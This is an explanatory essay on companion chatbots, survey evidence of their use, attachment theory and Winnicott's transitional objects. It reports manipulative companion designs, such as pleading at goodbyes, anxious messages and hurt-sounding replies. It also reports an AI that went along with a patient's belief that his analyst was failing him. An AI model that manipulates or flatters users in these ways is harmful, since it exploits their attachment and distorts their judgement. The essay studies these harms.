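# Transitional objects, attachment and the design of companion chatbots

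## Companion chatbots and the vocabulary of attachment

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system that a company builds, or a person uses, for an ongoing personal relationship. It may take the role of a friend, confidant or romantic partner. Some products are built mainly for this purpose, but people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT this way. Someone might first use one for help with a spreadsheet and later talk to it about a divorce.

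Long before chatbots existed, psychologists studied lasting bonds with things other than living people, including children's bonds with their blankets (Winnicott's "transitional objects"), adults' bonds with their heirlooms, and viewers' bonds with television characters. Attachment theory, which began as an account of infants and their caregivers, is now by far the most common theory in research on human–robot relationships, according to *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026).

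### Dedicated apps and general assistants

Replika, which launched in 2017, is one of the best-known dedicated companion apps. A user names a character, designs its appearance and chooses its role, such as friend or romantic partner. The user can then exchange messages with it or talk to it by voice call, and the app keeps a memory of earlier conversations. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) report in *She's Like a Person but Better* that Replika grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to over 30 million by August 2024, though these totals don't show how many people talk to their Replika in a given week. Character.AI, another large service, offers many characters, most of them written by other users.

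OpenAI presents ChatGPT as a tool and cautions against relying on it emotionally, but people still confide in it. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 204 heavy users, about half of them on Replika and half on ChatGPT, who had spent more than three hours a week with the chatbot for at least a month. They also interviewed 30. Some had come to use Replika as a writing assistant or ChatGPT as a confidant. The researchers concluded that companionship and assistance lie on one spectrum, and that the same person moves back and forth along it. Their sample came partly from online fan groups, so it shows what heavy users do but gives little evidence of how common such use is.

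### How many people use them

The best figure for the United Kingdom comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 adults about their past use of AI before starting an experiment. A third (33%) had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, but only 8% did so every week and 4% every day. For these purposes, 68% had used a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT and 5% a dedicated companion, presumably as shares of that third. Younger people were more likely to have used AI this way, and heavy users of AI were eleven times as likely as others.

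The widely cited American figure for AI companion use is 27%. It appeared in The Washington Post on 2 September 2026 and comes from an Elon University poll, published as the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026). YouGov interviewed 4,268 adult internet users for the poll in May 2026. The pollsters counted as a "companion user" anyone who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. One of these was to amuse or entertain oneself, so a person who had asked Gemini for a limerick once in that period would count. Later accounts tend to omit this broad definition. Boles (2026), in the Harvard Gazette article *Chatbot attachment issues*, gives the figure as 27% of Americans and mentions relationship advice, romantic chats and social connection, but not entertainment.

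The full tables that Rainie and Husser (2026) published alongside the report break down the 27%. Of these companion users, two thirds had used AI for entertainment, 38% for advice on personal matters, 32% to discuss their feelings, 20% when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. This means that about 5% of all online adults had turned to AI when lonely, and between 2% and 3% had used it for romance. ChatGPT was the main chatbot for 54% of the companion users, Gemini for 27% and Character.AI for 1%.

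The share of respondents who call the chatbot a friend depends on how the question is worded. The same thousand people answered two versions in the same week. When the choices were "a friend", "not a friend" or something more complicated, 31% chose friend. When they were given a scale that began with a tool like a search engine or a calculator, 17% said the chatbot had become somewhat like a friend or confidante, and 45% said it was just a tool.

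*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who used AI as a companion must have had one too. Kirk and colleagues mention reports of companion use as high as 70% among American teenagers, more than double Gallup's share. The gap is probably due more to differences in what the surveys counted than to differences in what teenagers do.

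Personal use of chatbots looks much rarer when measured by messages than by people. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. This is compatible with the surveys, because someone who talked to ChatGPT about a breakup on two evenings would answer yes to a pollster but account for very few messages. Occasional personal use is therefore common, while only a minority regularly use chatbots for companionship. Even a few per cent of users would be millions of people, since 49% of American adults had used a chatbot and 24% used one daily, according to a February 2026 Pew Research Center poll covered in ABC News' *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (2026).

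### What the developer decides

Unlike the maker of a blanket, the maker of a chatbot still controls how it behaves after people start using it, and can change that for every user at once. Six design decisions matter most for the user's bond with the chatbot: how warm it is, whether it claims to have feelings, what it remembers, when it is available, who starts a conversation, and what happens when the user leaves.

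A language model's warmth can be adjusted directly. Kirk and colleagues found a direction in the internal activations of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, that corresponds to what they call relationship-seeking behaviour. They could turn the behaviour up or down by adding or subtracting multiples of this direction (a "steering vector"), without changing the model's instructions. A multiplier of +1 gave the most sociable version, −1 gave the coldest and most formal, and 0 left the model unchanged. They then had another model score 100 AI models released between 2023 and 2025 on a ten-point scale of the same behaviour. Scores rose by about one point a year, and the typical 2025 model matched Llama with a multiplier of 0.28.

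Relationship-seeking behaviour, in their sense, has two parts. The first is humanlike cues: personality, jokes, simulated emotion and claims to have lived through things. The second is behaviour that builds a relationship, such as telling the user more about "itself" over time and signalling an investment in the user. Claims of feeling belong to the first part, and a developer can treat them separately from warmth, so a chatbot can respond kindly to a user's bad day without claiming to have missed the user.

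A chatbot needs memory of earlier conversations to be the same companion to the user each time. Kirk and colleagues varied this in their experiment by giving the model access to a participant's earlier chats or withholding them. Availability is the trait that people most clearly cannot match. The heavy users whom Manoli and colleagues studied valued the chatbot's constant availability and endless patience, which they did not regard as humanlike. Developers can choose whether to limit users' access.

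Most chatbots used to wait for the user to write, but many companion chatbots now write first. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built one called Day, which could open a chat by asking how a meeting had gone, and 22 adults talked with it for a month. The participants could stop whenever they liked, but the researchers had given Day conversational strategies that they disclosed only afterwards. Some participants felt pushed when Day kept probing one subject, and felt it was taking over when it said it was bored and changed the subject.

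The last decision is how the chatbot responds when a user leaves. It can answer "goodnight" with "goodnight", or it can plead, hint at something the user is about to miss, or write as though the user needed permission to go. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites an analysis in which popular companion apps commonly used such tactics to respond to goodbyes. The paper also describes a companion that sends anxious messages while the user is away or reacts badly when the user mentions other people.

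Users have some control over their chatbots, but only within the options the developer leaves open. In the Elon poll, 28% of companion users had told their chatbot how to treat them and 19% had named it. More than half (55%) had customised nothing, so the developer's defaults governed how the chatbot treated them. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2026) provides 368 test prompts for measuring such defaults. A model's reply may reinforce companionship, keep a boundary or do neither.

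### The four markers of attachment

The psychiatrist John Bowlby developed attachment theory to explain the tie between infants and their caregivers. A two-year-old in a park with her father can show four markers of attachment. She plays near his bench and follows him if he moves to another one, which is proximity maintenance, the wish to stay close to one particular person. If he leaves her with a stranger, she cries and searches for him, which is separation distress. When a dog barks at her, she runs to him and not to the nearest adult, because he is her safe haven, the person she goes to for comfort. Once she is calm, he is also her secure base, and she goes as far as the climbing frame, further than she would dare to go without him, glancing back now and then. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) uses these markers to compare chatbots with objects,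 celebrities, pets and people.

The mechanism behind the markers works somewhat like a thermostat. The child keeps track of how reachable her protector is. When a threat or a separation pushes her sense of security below a set point, she stops exploring and seeks him out, and when she feels secure again, she goes back to her game. Closeness is only a means to safety, which the system exists to provide.

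*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* treats a bond as an attachment only if the other party serves as a safe haven or secure base. A bond can be selective, enduring and rewarding, and a person may work hard to maintain it, without meeting this standard. To show that someone is attached to a machine, a researcher would need evidence that the person turns to it under distress and explores more confidently because of it. De Freitas holds that all four markers of attachment already appear in the use of AI companions, but researchers still dispute whether the evidence meets the stricter standard.

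Later psychologists extended the theory to adults' bonds with romantic partners, and then to bonds with pets. They also began to measure attachment *style*, which describes a person rather than a particular bond. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) describes the usual two scales, anxiety and avoidance; people who score low on both are considered secure. An anxious style may make someone more likely to cling to a chatbot, but a high anxiety score does not by itself show that they have formed a bond with one.

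The father in the park has his own motivation to protect and comfort the girl. Psychologists call it the caregiving system. De Freitas argues that AI companions, unlike most other objects of attachment, engage this system as well. A chatbot that sounds hurt may keep a user in the conversation because the user wants to look after it.

### Terms that are easy to confuse with attachment

*Liking* is the pleasure an experience gives, and *wanting* is the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but Kirk and colleagues base their study on the fact that liking and wanting can separate, so that a person keeps seeking something that pleases them less and less. Neither amounts to attachment, since a person can like and want crisps without being attached to them.

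A *habit* is a routine that a cue sets off, such as opening an app on the bus. The habit may be strong even if the app is replaceable. One respondent in the Elon poll would swap their current AI tool for a better one with no emotional response. An attached person would refuse the swap, much as a toddler would refuse to have their father replaced by a nicer one.

*Anthropomorphism* means attributing human qualities to something that is not human. Yun and colleagues list turns of phrase, displays of memory and emotional responsiveness as features of chatbots that prompt it. People can bond with a chatbot without believing it is a kind of person. Manoli and colleagues interviewed users who were deeply attached to a chatbot but denied that it had sentience or any claim to rights. Such users may therefore learn nothing new from a reminder that "this is only a machine".

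A *parasocial relationship* is a one-sided emotional bond with a media figure or a fictional character, such as a viewer's bond with a newsreader who has never heard of them. Kirk and colleagues apply the term to chatbots, and *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) combines it with attachment theory. The term fits chatbots imperfectly because a chatbot replies, and may remember the name of the user's sister, so the conversation is two-way even if the chatbot does not care about the user. In the Elon poll, 36% of companion users agreed that AI cares about their well-being.

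*Emotional dependence* is reliance on a chatbot for emotional needs that is hard to reduce and that either crowds out other sources of support or persists despite harm. Talking to a chatbot every night does not meet this definition if the person could easily stop and still sees friends. Intellectual dependence is a separate concern, about thinking for oneself. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports another Elon poll, in which 39% of language-model users felt they were growing overly dependent on AI for answers. That figure should not be added to counts of people who rely on a chatbot for comfort.

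*Addiction* is the severe end, where a person has lost control over a behaviour that damages their health or livelihood, as can happen with drinking or gambling. Kirk and colleagues regard such cases as rare and expect a milder, much more common harm, in which an activity takes hours that would have gone to sleep, exercise or other people. People use the word "addicted" loosely (half of Americans say they are addicted to their phones), so a survey in which users say they are addicted to a chatbot is weak evidence of addiction in this sense.

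### The question for the evidence

Attachment is not harmful in itself. De Freitas told Boles that a bond with an AI can bring "a sense of security and support" and make a person more resilient, and that the risk is becoming vulnerable to what the company does. Attachment theory supports taking the benefit seriously, because a child with a secure base explores further from it. It also suggests that the bond would be failing if a person kept returning to the chatbot as a safe haven without ever setting out from it.

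It can be hard to tell from a chat log alone whether a bond with a chatbot helps a person live the rest of their life or replaces it. Suppose two people each spend an hour every evening telling a chatbot how nervous other people make them. One joins a choir, while the other stops answering a friend's calls. Both might tell a pollster that they feel attached, comforted and less alone. Gallup's survey had this limit too. It found that young people who used AI as a companion were lonelier than the rest, but it could not show whether loneliness had led them to the chatbot, whether the chatbot had affected their social lives, or whether something else explained both. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what people do when they are not chatting and what they would have done without the chatbot.

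## Winnicott's transitional object and its application to chatbots

Donald Winnicott, a London paediatrician and psychoanalyst, described a bond with an object that helps a child relate to other people and then fades by itself. He read his paper to the British Psycho-Analytical Society in May 1951 and published it as *Transitional Objects and Transitional Phenomena* (Winnicott, 1953). People now use "transitional object" for almost any comforting thing, but Winnicott meant something narrower, and the details matter when applying the term to a chatbot.

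### The intermediate area and the first possession

Psychoanalysts at the time usually described a person as having an inner world of feelings and fantasies and an outer life among people and things. Winnicott added a third region, the intermediate area of experience, to which both contribute. A girl who rides a stick as a horse is playing in this area, and a sensible adult doesn't ask her whether it is really a stick or a horse. Winnicott believed that nobody finishes the work of keeping inner and outer reality separate yet connected, and that the intermediate area gives people a rest from it. Adults find the same rest in art and religion. He set one limit for adults, who seem mad to others if they insist that everyone else accept a private illusion as fact.

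A baby enters this area through what Winnicott called the first not-me possession. Newborns suck their fists, and older children love teddy bears. Between these stages, usually starting at four to twelve months, a baby may become attached to the corner of a blanket, a bundle of wool or even a tune, and need it to fall asleep or hold off anxiety. When it is a soft thing such as a blanket, Winnicott called it a transitional object. In his theory, the object stands for the mother's breast, but it matters just as much that it is *not* the breast, because the baby is starting to deal with something outside itself. Parents help by never asking whether the baby invented the object or found it.

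His main illustration is a pair of brothers. The younger, Y, weaned easily at four months and soon became attached to the end of a blanket, where the stitching stopped. He liked to tickle his nose with a bit of wool that stuck out, and he named it "Baa" as soon as he could form words. From about age one, he could accept a soft green jersey with a red tie in its place. When he was given his Baa, he would suck it and stop being anxious, and if it was near bedtime he would fall asleep within minutes.

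The older brother, X, was breastfed for seven months, never sucked his thumb and, in his mother's words, had "nothing to fall back on" when he was weaned. At twelve months he adopted a toy rabbit, which he kept until he was five or six. Winnicott did not count the rabbit as a transitional object. X cuddled it for comfort but still needed his mother in person, whereas a true transitional object would have been more important to him than she was. As an adult he was still strongly attached to her and had not married, while Y had three healthy children.

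The brothers illustrate the distinction clearly, but they are weak evidence that it matters for later life. Winnicott relied on one mother's memories, and he knew how both men had turned out when he classified their toys. The pattern is also less clear in the table of seven children from the same family, which Winnicott reprinted in his *Collected Papers* (1958). One of Y's daughters had only her thumb and was developing well. One boy had a protective object called "Ee", and Winnicott labelled him "latent psychopathic". Later experiments used better methods to test what blankets do for children.

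### The seven qualities

Winnicott listed seven qualities of the infant's relationship with the transitional object. First, the infant assumes rights over the object and the adults agree, though the infant gives up some omnipotence from the start, since wishing will not bring a blanket out from behind the cot. Second, the infant cuddles the object and also, in excitement, loves and mutilates it. Third, the object must never change unless the infant changes it. A mother who understands this lets it get dirty and even smelly, because washing it would break the continuity of the infant's experience and might destroy the object's meaning.

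Fourth, the object must survive the infant's love, hatred and sometimes plain aggression. *Friston, Free Energy, and Psychoanalytic Psychotherapy* describes how a child can safely hug a toy, hate it, throw it away, recover it and forgive it, and so build up a store of stories about how people get on with one another. Fifth, the object must seem to the infant to have warmth, movement, texture or some other sign of a reality of its own. Sixth, adults see the object as coming from outside, but the baby doesn't, though the baby isn't hallucinating it either.

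The seventh quality is that the child withdraws feeling from the object over several years ("decathects" it, in the psychoanalytic term). The object passes into a kind of limbo, neither forgotten nor mourned. It loses its meaning because the experience it once provided has spread into play and, later, into the whole of cultural life. An eleven-year-old boy called Angus told Winnicott that he had given away a purple rabbit with red eyes because it was naughty, but that it still visited him and he liked it to. His mother was surprised that he remembered it. A healthy child's wider interests last even through a low mood, but the early need for the object can return when deprivation threatens.

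### Gradual disillusionment

The other half of the theory is about the parent. At first a "good enough" mother, who need not be the baby's own, adapts almost completely to the baby's needs. She offers milk just when the baby is ready to imagine it, and the baby has the illusion of having created it. She then adapts less and less as the baby becomes able to cope with her failures. The baby copes by learning that frustration ends, and by beginning to think, remember and imagine. *Pragmatism or idealism* (Xie, Yan and Peng, 2023), a review of Winnicott's ideas, describes how the mother turns back towards her own life and the baby learns from her slower responses that its wishes do not control the world.

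Winnicott thought that if a mother kept up her early perfection for too long, it would disturb the child. "The object that behaves perfectly becomes no better than an hallucination", he wrote. The "object" here is the mother, not the blanket, because psychoanalysts use the word for someone a person relates to. Her failures make her real, someone the baby can hate as well as love. Winnicott also thought that a mother who merely stops breast-feeding, without the gradual process behind weaning, has not weaned the child.

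Winnicott only briefly linked his theory to addiction and fetishism. He suggested that addiction is a regression to the early stage when nobody challenges the baby's illusion, and that a fetish is a particular object, or type of object, that persists from that stage into adult life and becomes tied to a delusion about the mother's body. He offered no cases of addiction, and he objected when another analyst, Wulff, called children's comforters "fetish objects", because he considered comforters healthy and universal. So the theory gives no reason to treat a comforting thing as a first step towards addiction. There may also be little chatbot addiction to explain so far. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies that did not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

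### A blanket and a chatbot compared

The table compares a typical companion chatbot with Winnicott's seven qualities, in his order. The last row is an addition to his list, because it covers a question that hardly arises with a blanket.

| Question | Blanket | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls it? | The child, with the parents' agreement | The user starts chats and shapes the character, within limits that the developer sets |
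| Can the user be both loving and rough with it? | Yes, the child cuddles and chews it | Only in words, and the developer decides how it responds to them |
| Who can alter it? | The child; sensible parents leave it alone | The user through settings, and the developer at any time |
| Does it survive anger? | Yes, usually with some damage | Usually, but a developer can make it answer as though hurt |
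| Does it seem to have a life of its own? | Yes, mostly through the child's imagination | Yes, mostly through behaviour that the developer built |
| Did the user create it or find it? | Nobody asks | Partly both, but subscription bills and update notices point to the company |
| Can it lose meaning gradually? | Yes, it can lie in a cupboard for years | Yes, unless its messages keep drawing the user back or the company shuts it down first |
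| Does it make demands? | Only those the child imagines | It can, by writing first or expressing distress |

The chatbot's demands on the user change the bond most. Winnicott's infant has no obligations to the blanket, and a child can decide that a bear is lonely and decide the next day that it has cheered up. A user whose chatbot writes "I missed you" has less freedom to decide what it feels. Such a message can engage the user's caregiving system, which De Freitas discusses in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*.

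A companion chatbot also resembles the mother of the first weeks in Winnicott's theory more than it resembles a blanket. It answers at three in the morning in exactly the tone the user likes, much as the mother adapts almost perfectly to her baby. She later adapts less, but most chatbots have nothing built in to make them do the same. An advice column from the American Psychoanalytic Association makes a similar criticism using the analyst Heinz Kohut's terms. It says that chatbots mirror the user without limit and never supply "optimal frustration", the manageable disappointments that teach people they are not the centre of the universe.

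### A companion that changes overnight

Suppose a woman called Ruth has talked to a companion chatbot named Wren most evenings for a year. She chose the name, taught it to tease her and told it about her mother's illness. One night the developer replaces Wren's language model. The next evening Wren is polite, but doesn't tease her or ask about her mother. Ruth tells a friend that it is like talking to a stranger.

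In Winnicott's terms, the update is like washing a child's blanket. Wren's name and picture are the same, but the continuity has gone, and Ruth did not choose the change. If she had turned off the teasing herself, the words on her screen might have been identical, but we would expect much less harm, based on Winnicott's third quality. Y, for example, moved from a blanket to a green jersey without trouble. The update also showed that much of Wren belonged to the company, which Ruth had never needed to consider.

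Her grief suggests that Wren had not yet lost its importance to her, as it might have if she had drifted away over some months while seeing more of her friends. It doesn't show that the bond was unhealthy, since a thriving toddler may howl when a favourite blanket is washed.

Winnicott's account of disillusionment gives little support to the idea that the update did Ruth good by exposing her to reality. A good enough parent disappoints the child a little at a time, as the child becomes able to bear it, and the frustration ends. The developer made one large change on its own timetable and left it in place, which is closer to stopping breastfeeding without weaning.

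*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who over-rely on companion chatbots, supports the point about continuity. Repeated conversations led the teenagers to form expectations about what the companion would remember and how it would speak. Those expectations affected whether they experienced it as the same entity over time, and made interruptions and memory failures hurt. Ruth's case is made up, but companies have altered real companions in much the same way, and what their users did is better evidence.

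### Analysts who apply the idea to AI

Psychoanalytic writers usually argue that a chatbot can work as a transitional object under certain conditions, though few claim that it is one. The fullest clinical account is Qiao's essay *The Inner Negotiator*, published by the American Psychoanalytic Association. Qiao's patient M, who had suffered early trauma, wrote a long prompt telling ChatGPT to speak slowly, name small shifts in his emotions and question his impulses. When he asked for help with a second email to someone who had not answered his first, ChatGPT suggested that he was anxious and might want to pause. He used it most during Qiao's holidays and brought his notes to the next session.

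Qiao calls ChatGPT a "strange transitional object" because it talks back and gives the user an illusion of complete control. M gradually noticed flaws in that illusion. ChatGPT's character changed with the prompt. When the voice feature misheard him, it confidently sympathized with something he had not said, and he felt "hollowed out". Qiao thinks this disillusionment served its proper purpose. M's use later fell considerably without Qiao asking him to cut down, which roughly fits the seventh quality.

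A second patient, N, was also severely traumatised but was early in treatment and came only once a week. He produced vast amounts of text with AI and used it to confirm his belief that Qiao was failing him, which the AI's replies supported. Qiao attributes the difference to M's ability, built up over years of analysis, to observe himself in a relationship from the outside.

Two patients cannot establish this, because M and N differed in the length and frequency of their treatment and no doubt in much else. M's heavy use began during a period of separations, so it may have fallen because that period passed. Qiao, who uses AI extensively and sits on the association's commission on AI, acknowledges the risk of optimism and concedes that analyst and patient may be admiring M's sophistication together to avoid something less comfortable.

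Winnicott's own paper contains another explanation. He held that an infant can use a transitional object only while its inner image of the caregiver is alive and good enough, and that this image depends on real care. If the care fails for long enough, the object becomes meaningless too. M had a dependable person to bring his notes back to, while N had barely begun to form such a relationship. On this reading, a chatbot can extend a good relationship across a gap in contact but has much less to offer someone without such a relationship, so the loneliest users would benefit least.

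Schimmenti and Costanzo (2026), in *Between echo and presence*, are more cautious. They describe chatbots as provisional companions with which people can reflect on themselves, play with symbols and rehearse ways of relating. For example, someone might practise telling a brother that he has been unkind. They warn of misattunement, dependence and the reinforcement of emotions that the person has not worked through. The word "provisional" is central to their argument, because rehearsing is useful mainly if the person eventually talks to the brother.

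Ezra and Mishali (2026) built the most developed theory, the "Dynamic Transitional Object", mainly for intellectual work. In *AI & Society*, they ask why some people grow through using generative AI while others only produce a convincing show of competence. They argue that growth requires *metabolization*, or turning AI-generated material into thought of one's own. For example, a student might argue with a chatbot's essay plan until she could defend her own version without the chatbot's help. *Epistemic seduction*, a designed pull towards skipping that effort, hinders metabolization. Ezra and Mishali conclude that the user's stance, not the technology, determines the outcome.

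That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own account of seduction. If designers can make a product seductive, two people with the same stance may fare differently with different products. In a companion paper, Mishali and Ezra borrow ideas from relapse prevention and advise people to notice small acts of delegation early. They treat AI use as something to manage and don't call for abstinence.

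The concept appeals partly because it lets clinicians discuss AI without alarm. *Fear and Prompting* argues that psychotherapists in a moral panic have split the human too sharply from the technological, and offers transitional phenomena as a "less persecutory" frame. But the frame does not settle whether a given use is healthy. Members of a discussion group at the International Psychoanalytical Association (IPA, 2025) wrote that the use of AI as "a transitional object or fetish" had come to mind, though Winnicott considered the two very different.

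### The objection that a blanket is passive and has no commercial owner

Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at MIT, made the main objection long before today's chatbots. Turkle (2006) argued in *Diary* that dolls and teddy bears could play the transitional role because they did nothing and the child had to supply the meaning. A digital doll that cries or says "Hug me!" already expresses wishes, and "projection gives way to engagement". Turkle had once considered ELIZA, an early chatbot that mirrored people's statements back to them, no more threatening than an interactive diary, since people talked to it only "as if" it were a person. By 2006 Turkle wondered whether that view had been too relaxed. Cooperman (2026) describes in *Artificial Intimacy* how Turkle's new book of the same name extends the argument to chatbots and smart toys, which create the scenario and leave the child to choose among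 the options.

Other critics also object that a company owns the chatbot. In the Center for Humane Technology's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We’re Not Ready*, the researcher Zak Stein points out that a teddy bear never adapts its personality to maximise engagement. Stein thinks companion chatbots give adults a transitional object again and teach them to prefer being soothed by something outside themselves. Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back?* warns that a child's AI "friend" could vanish overnight if the company closes.

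Winnicott did not require a transitional object to be passive. The fifth quality he listed is that the object must seem to show signs of life, and he accepted that a tune could be a transitional object, or that an infant might have none except the mother herself. Turkle's defenders can point to the word "seem", since the infant supplies most of a blanket's vitality, while a developer supplies most of a chatbot's. The objection then becomes the narrower and stronger one that activity is a problem when it leaves the user less to imagine or serves somebody else's purpose.

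Stein's test for a healthy bond is hard to reconcile with Winnicott's account. Stein says that a healthy child, asked to choose between teddy bear and mother, will pick the mother every time. Winnicott said that a true transitional object is more important than the mother. By Stein's test, X's bond with the rabbit would count as healthy, while Y's bond with Baa might not. The two may not be describing the same thing, though, since a child could need the blanket at bedtime and still name the mother if asked. Winnicott also expected the intermediate area to continue into adulthood, even though the particular blanket would be outgrown.

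A child doesn't have full control over a blanket either. Parents could wash it or throw it out, but they hold back because they know what it means to the child. A developer could show similar restraint by keeping an old version available or letting users decide when to switch. But parents gain nothing if a child clings to a blanket for an extra year, while a company that earns money from use may gain a great deal from continued attachment. The replies don't resolve this part of the ownership objection. A therapist who commented on Stein's interview made a related point, that a child with a teddy bear is still surrounded by people who care for her, whereas an AI companion often replaces them.

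Qiao replies that users can eventually see through the illusion because they notice the chatbot's faults. But these faults occur at random, regardless of what the user can bear, and better speech recognition would remove the one that disturbed M. If chatbots keep improving, gradual disillusionment will have to come from deliberate design or from the user's other relationships.

### Which of these claims are testable

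No observation could show whether a blanket stands for the breast or whether addiction is a return to infancy. Ezra and Mishali's claim about stance could become equally untestable. If researchers decide who "metabolized" the material by looking at who did well, the claim is true by definition. To test it, they would need to measure stance first and then see whether it predicts what people can do once they no longer have the AI.

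Several other claims can be tested fairly directly. To test the third quality, researchers could give people a companion for a month, then let half of them make a change to it and impose the same change on the rest. Winnicott's theory predicts more distress in the second group. If both groups were equally upset, the companion's sameness would matter but the user's control over it would not. To test gradual disillusionment, researchers could make one group's chatbot less accommodating in small steps, make another's less accommodating all at once, and leave a third's unchanged. They would then compare how people in each group manage a bad evening without the chatbot.

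Testing the passivity objection requires comparing a silent object with a talking one, ideally the same object. *Conversing with Objects toward Fluid Human and Artificial Identities during Life Transitions* (2026) suggests that this is feasible. Its participants used a chatbot to converse with things they already treasured, including two penguin dolls that one woman had taken to a new home for company. Some told their objects about stress and looked to them for support. A comparison group whose objects stayed silent would show what the talking adds.

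Fading is harder to study, because a drop in messages could mean that the user has moved to a rival app. Researchers would have to follow the person as well as the account, and check that well-being and contact with others did not fall as use declined. Winnicott's condition about real care gives the clearest test. If he was right, people who already have someone dependable should gain most from a companion chatbot, whereas people who have nobody should gain most if chatbots can make up for missing relationships, as is commonly hoped.

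## Studies of children with blankets, soft toys and talking toys

### The playroom experiments

Winnicott relied on his own observations and on what mothers told him. In 1975 the psychologists Passman and Weisberg tested the blanket's effect in an experiment. They left young children in an unfamiliar playroom with their mother, their blanket, a favourite hard toy or no special object, and observed how much they played, explored and cried. Passman reports in the encyclopedia entry *Security Objects* that, for children attached to their blanket, it was as comforting as their mother. Children with a hard toy or no special object played less and cried more. Fortuna, Baor and colleagues (2014) add in *Attachment to inanimate objects and early childcare* that children with their attachment object kept playing without distress for as long as children whose mothers were in the room.

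The blanket did not help in this way if children were not attached to it. These children settled relatively badly and were more upset, though their blankets were presumably just as soft and also came from home. Softness and familiarity therefore can't explain the result, and the bond itself seems to matter. But researchers can't assign toddlers to be attached to a blanket, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as temperament.

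The experiment measured two of the markers of attachment. Less crying suggests that the blanket was a safe haven, and more exploring that it was a secure base. An object that cannot speak, move or care about anyone can apparently serve both functions for a while.

Pacifiers gave a different result. Halonen and Passman (1978), in *Pacifiers' Effects upon Play and Separations from the Mother*, observed 48 one-year-olds in a similar playroom with their mother, a pacifier or no familiar object. The pacifier generally helped infants play more and stay away from their mother for longer, though less than the mother's presence did. It helped even infants whose mothers did not rate them as attached to it, but it tended to help more as the rating rose. Sucking probably calms babies whether or not they are attached to the pacifier.

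A chatbot might comfort people the way the pacifier does or the way the blanket does. If it calms someone who has never used it before in ten minutes, it is working more like the pacifier, perhaps because typing out a worry and getting a kind answer is soothing in itself. To test for the blanket's kind of comfort, researchers would have to study people already bonded with a particular chatbot and check whether another equally pleasant chatbot comforts them less.

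Passman found in 1977 that the comfort children got from a blanket in a new situation could also help them learn. Later work showed that children only needed to see the blanket, not touch it. Photographs, films and tape recordings of the mother also helped children adjust. These findings remove one simple objection to comparing a chatbot with a blanket, which is that people can't hold text on a screen.

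Passman and Adams (1982), in *Preferences for Mothers and Security Blankets and Their Effectiveness as Reinforcers*, studied 100 preschool children. The children chose their mother more often than the blanket, and also responded more often when she was the reward than when the blanket was. As a group, they passed Zak Stein's test of choosing the mother over the teddy bear. The results are less consistent with Winnicott's claim that a true transitional object matters more than the mother.

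### Medical check-ups and more frightening situations

The best evidence that blankets reduce distress comes from *The Presence of Security Blankets or Mothers (or Both) Affects Distress* (Ybarra, Passman and Eisenberg, 2000), a study of 64 three-year-olds during four routine medical procedures. Only some of the children were attached to a blanket. The researchers randomly assigned each child to have the mother, the blanket, both or neither. Among children attached to a blanket, the blanket reduced distress as much as the mother did. The measurements included heart rate and systolic blood pressure, so the result did not depend only on how calm the children looked.

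Having both the mother and the blanket was no better than having one of them. Perhaps the blanket substitutes for the mother and so adds little when she is there. Or perhaps children with their mothers were already about as calm as three-year-olds get during a medical examination. The study had an average of eight children in each of its eight groups (two kinds of child and four kinds of company), so it could easily have missed a small extra benefit.

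If chatbots work in the same way, they should help most when nobody else is available and add little when a good friend is present. A study that compares chatbot users only with people left alone could not test this. It would also need a group with human company and, ideally, a group with both a chatbot and human company.

Passman had already compared blankets with mothers in a 1976 experiment, under conditions of higher arousal, meaning greater alarm or agitation. *Security Objects* reports the conclusion that a blanket may comfort a child less well than the mother does when a situation is particularly arousing or threatening. Van IJzendoorn, Goossens and colleagues (1983) likewise say in *Attachment to Soft Objects* that soft objects can reduce anxiety and encourage exploration as long as the situation is not too stressful.

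A routine check-up evidently falls within the limit. The experiments don't show where an adult's limit would lie, but they are a reason not to generalise from mild distress to severe distress. If a chatbot reliably helps someone after a bad day at work, that is weak evidence that it will help as much on the night a parent dies, though the person may reasonably expect it to. A chatbot also carries a risk that a blanket doesn't, because it can give a frightened person bad advice.

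### Which children become attached to an object

Many American children have a comfort object, but most children in some other places do not. *Security Objects* reports that 60% of American children have at least a mild attachment to a soft object and 32% have a strong one. Rates in the Netherlands, Sweden and New Zealand are similar. In Korea only 18% of children were attached to a blanket, compared with 34% of Korean-born children living in the United States. In Italy the figure was 5% in the countryside, 31% in Rome and 62% among foreign children living in Rome.

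The usual explanation is that children have a greater need for a substitute when they spend more time away from their mothers, especially at night. Van IJzendoorn and colleagues cite cross-cultural research in which children whose caregivers were always available, even at night, hardly ever became attached to an object. But this doesn't fully explain why only 16% of London children had a special object, since it seems unlikely that London parents of the time were so much more available than Dutch ones. Researchers also used different definitions; Van IJzendoorn and colleagues, for instance, counted only attachments that had lasted more than six months.

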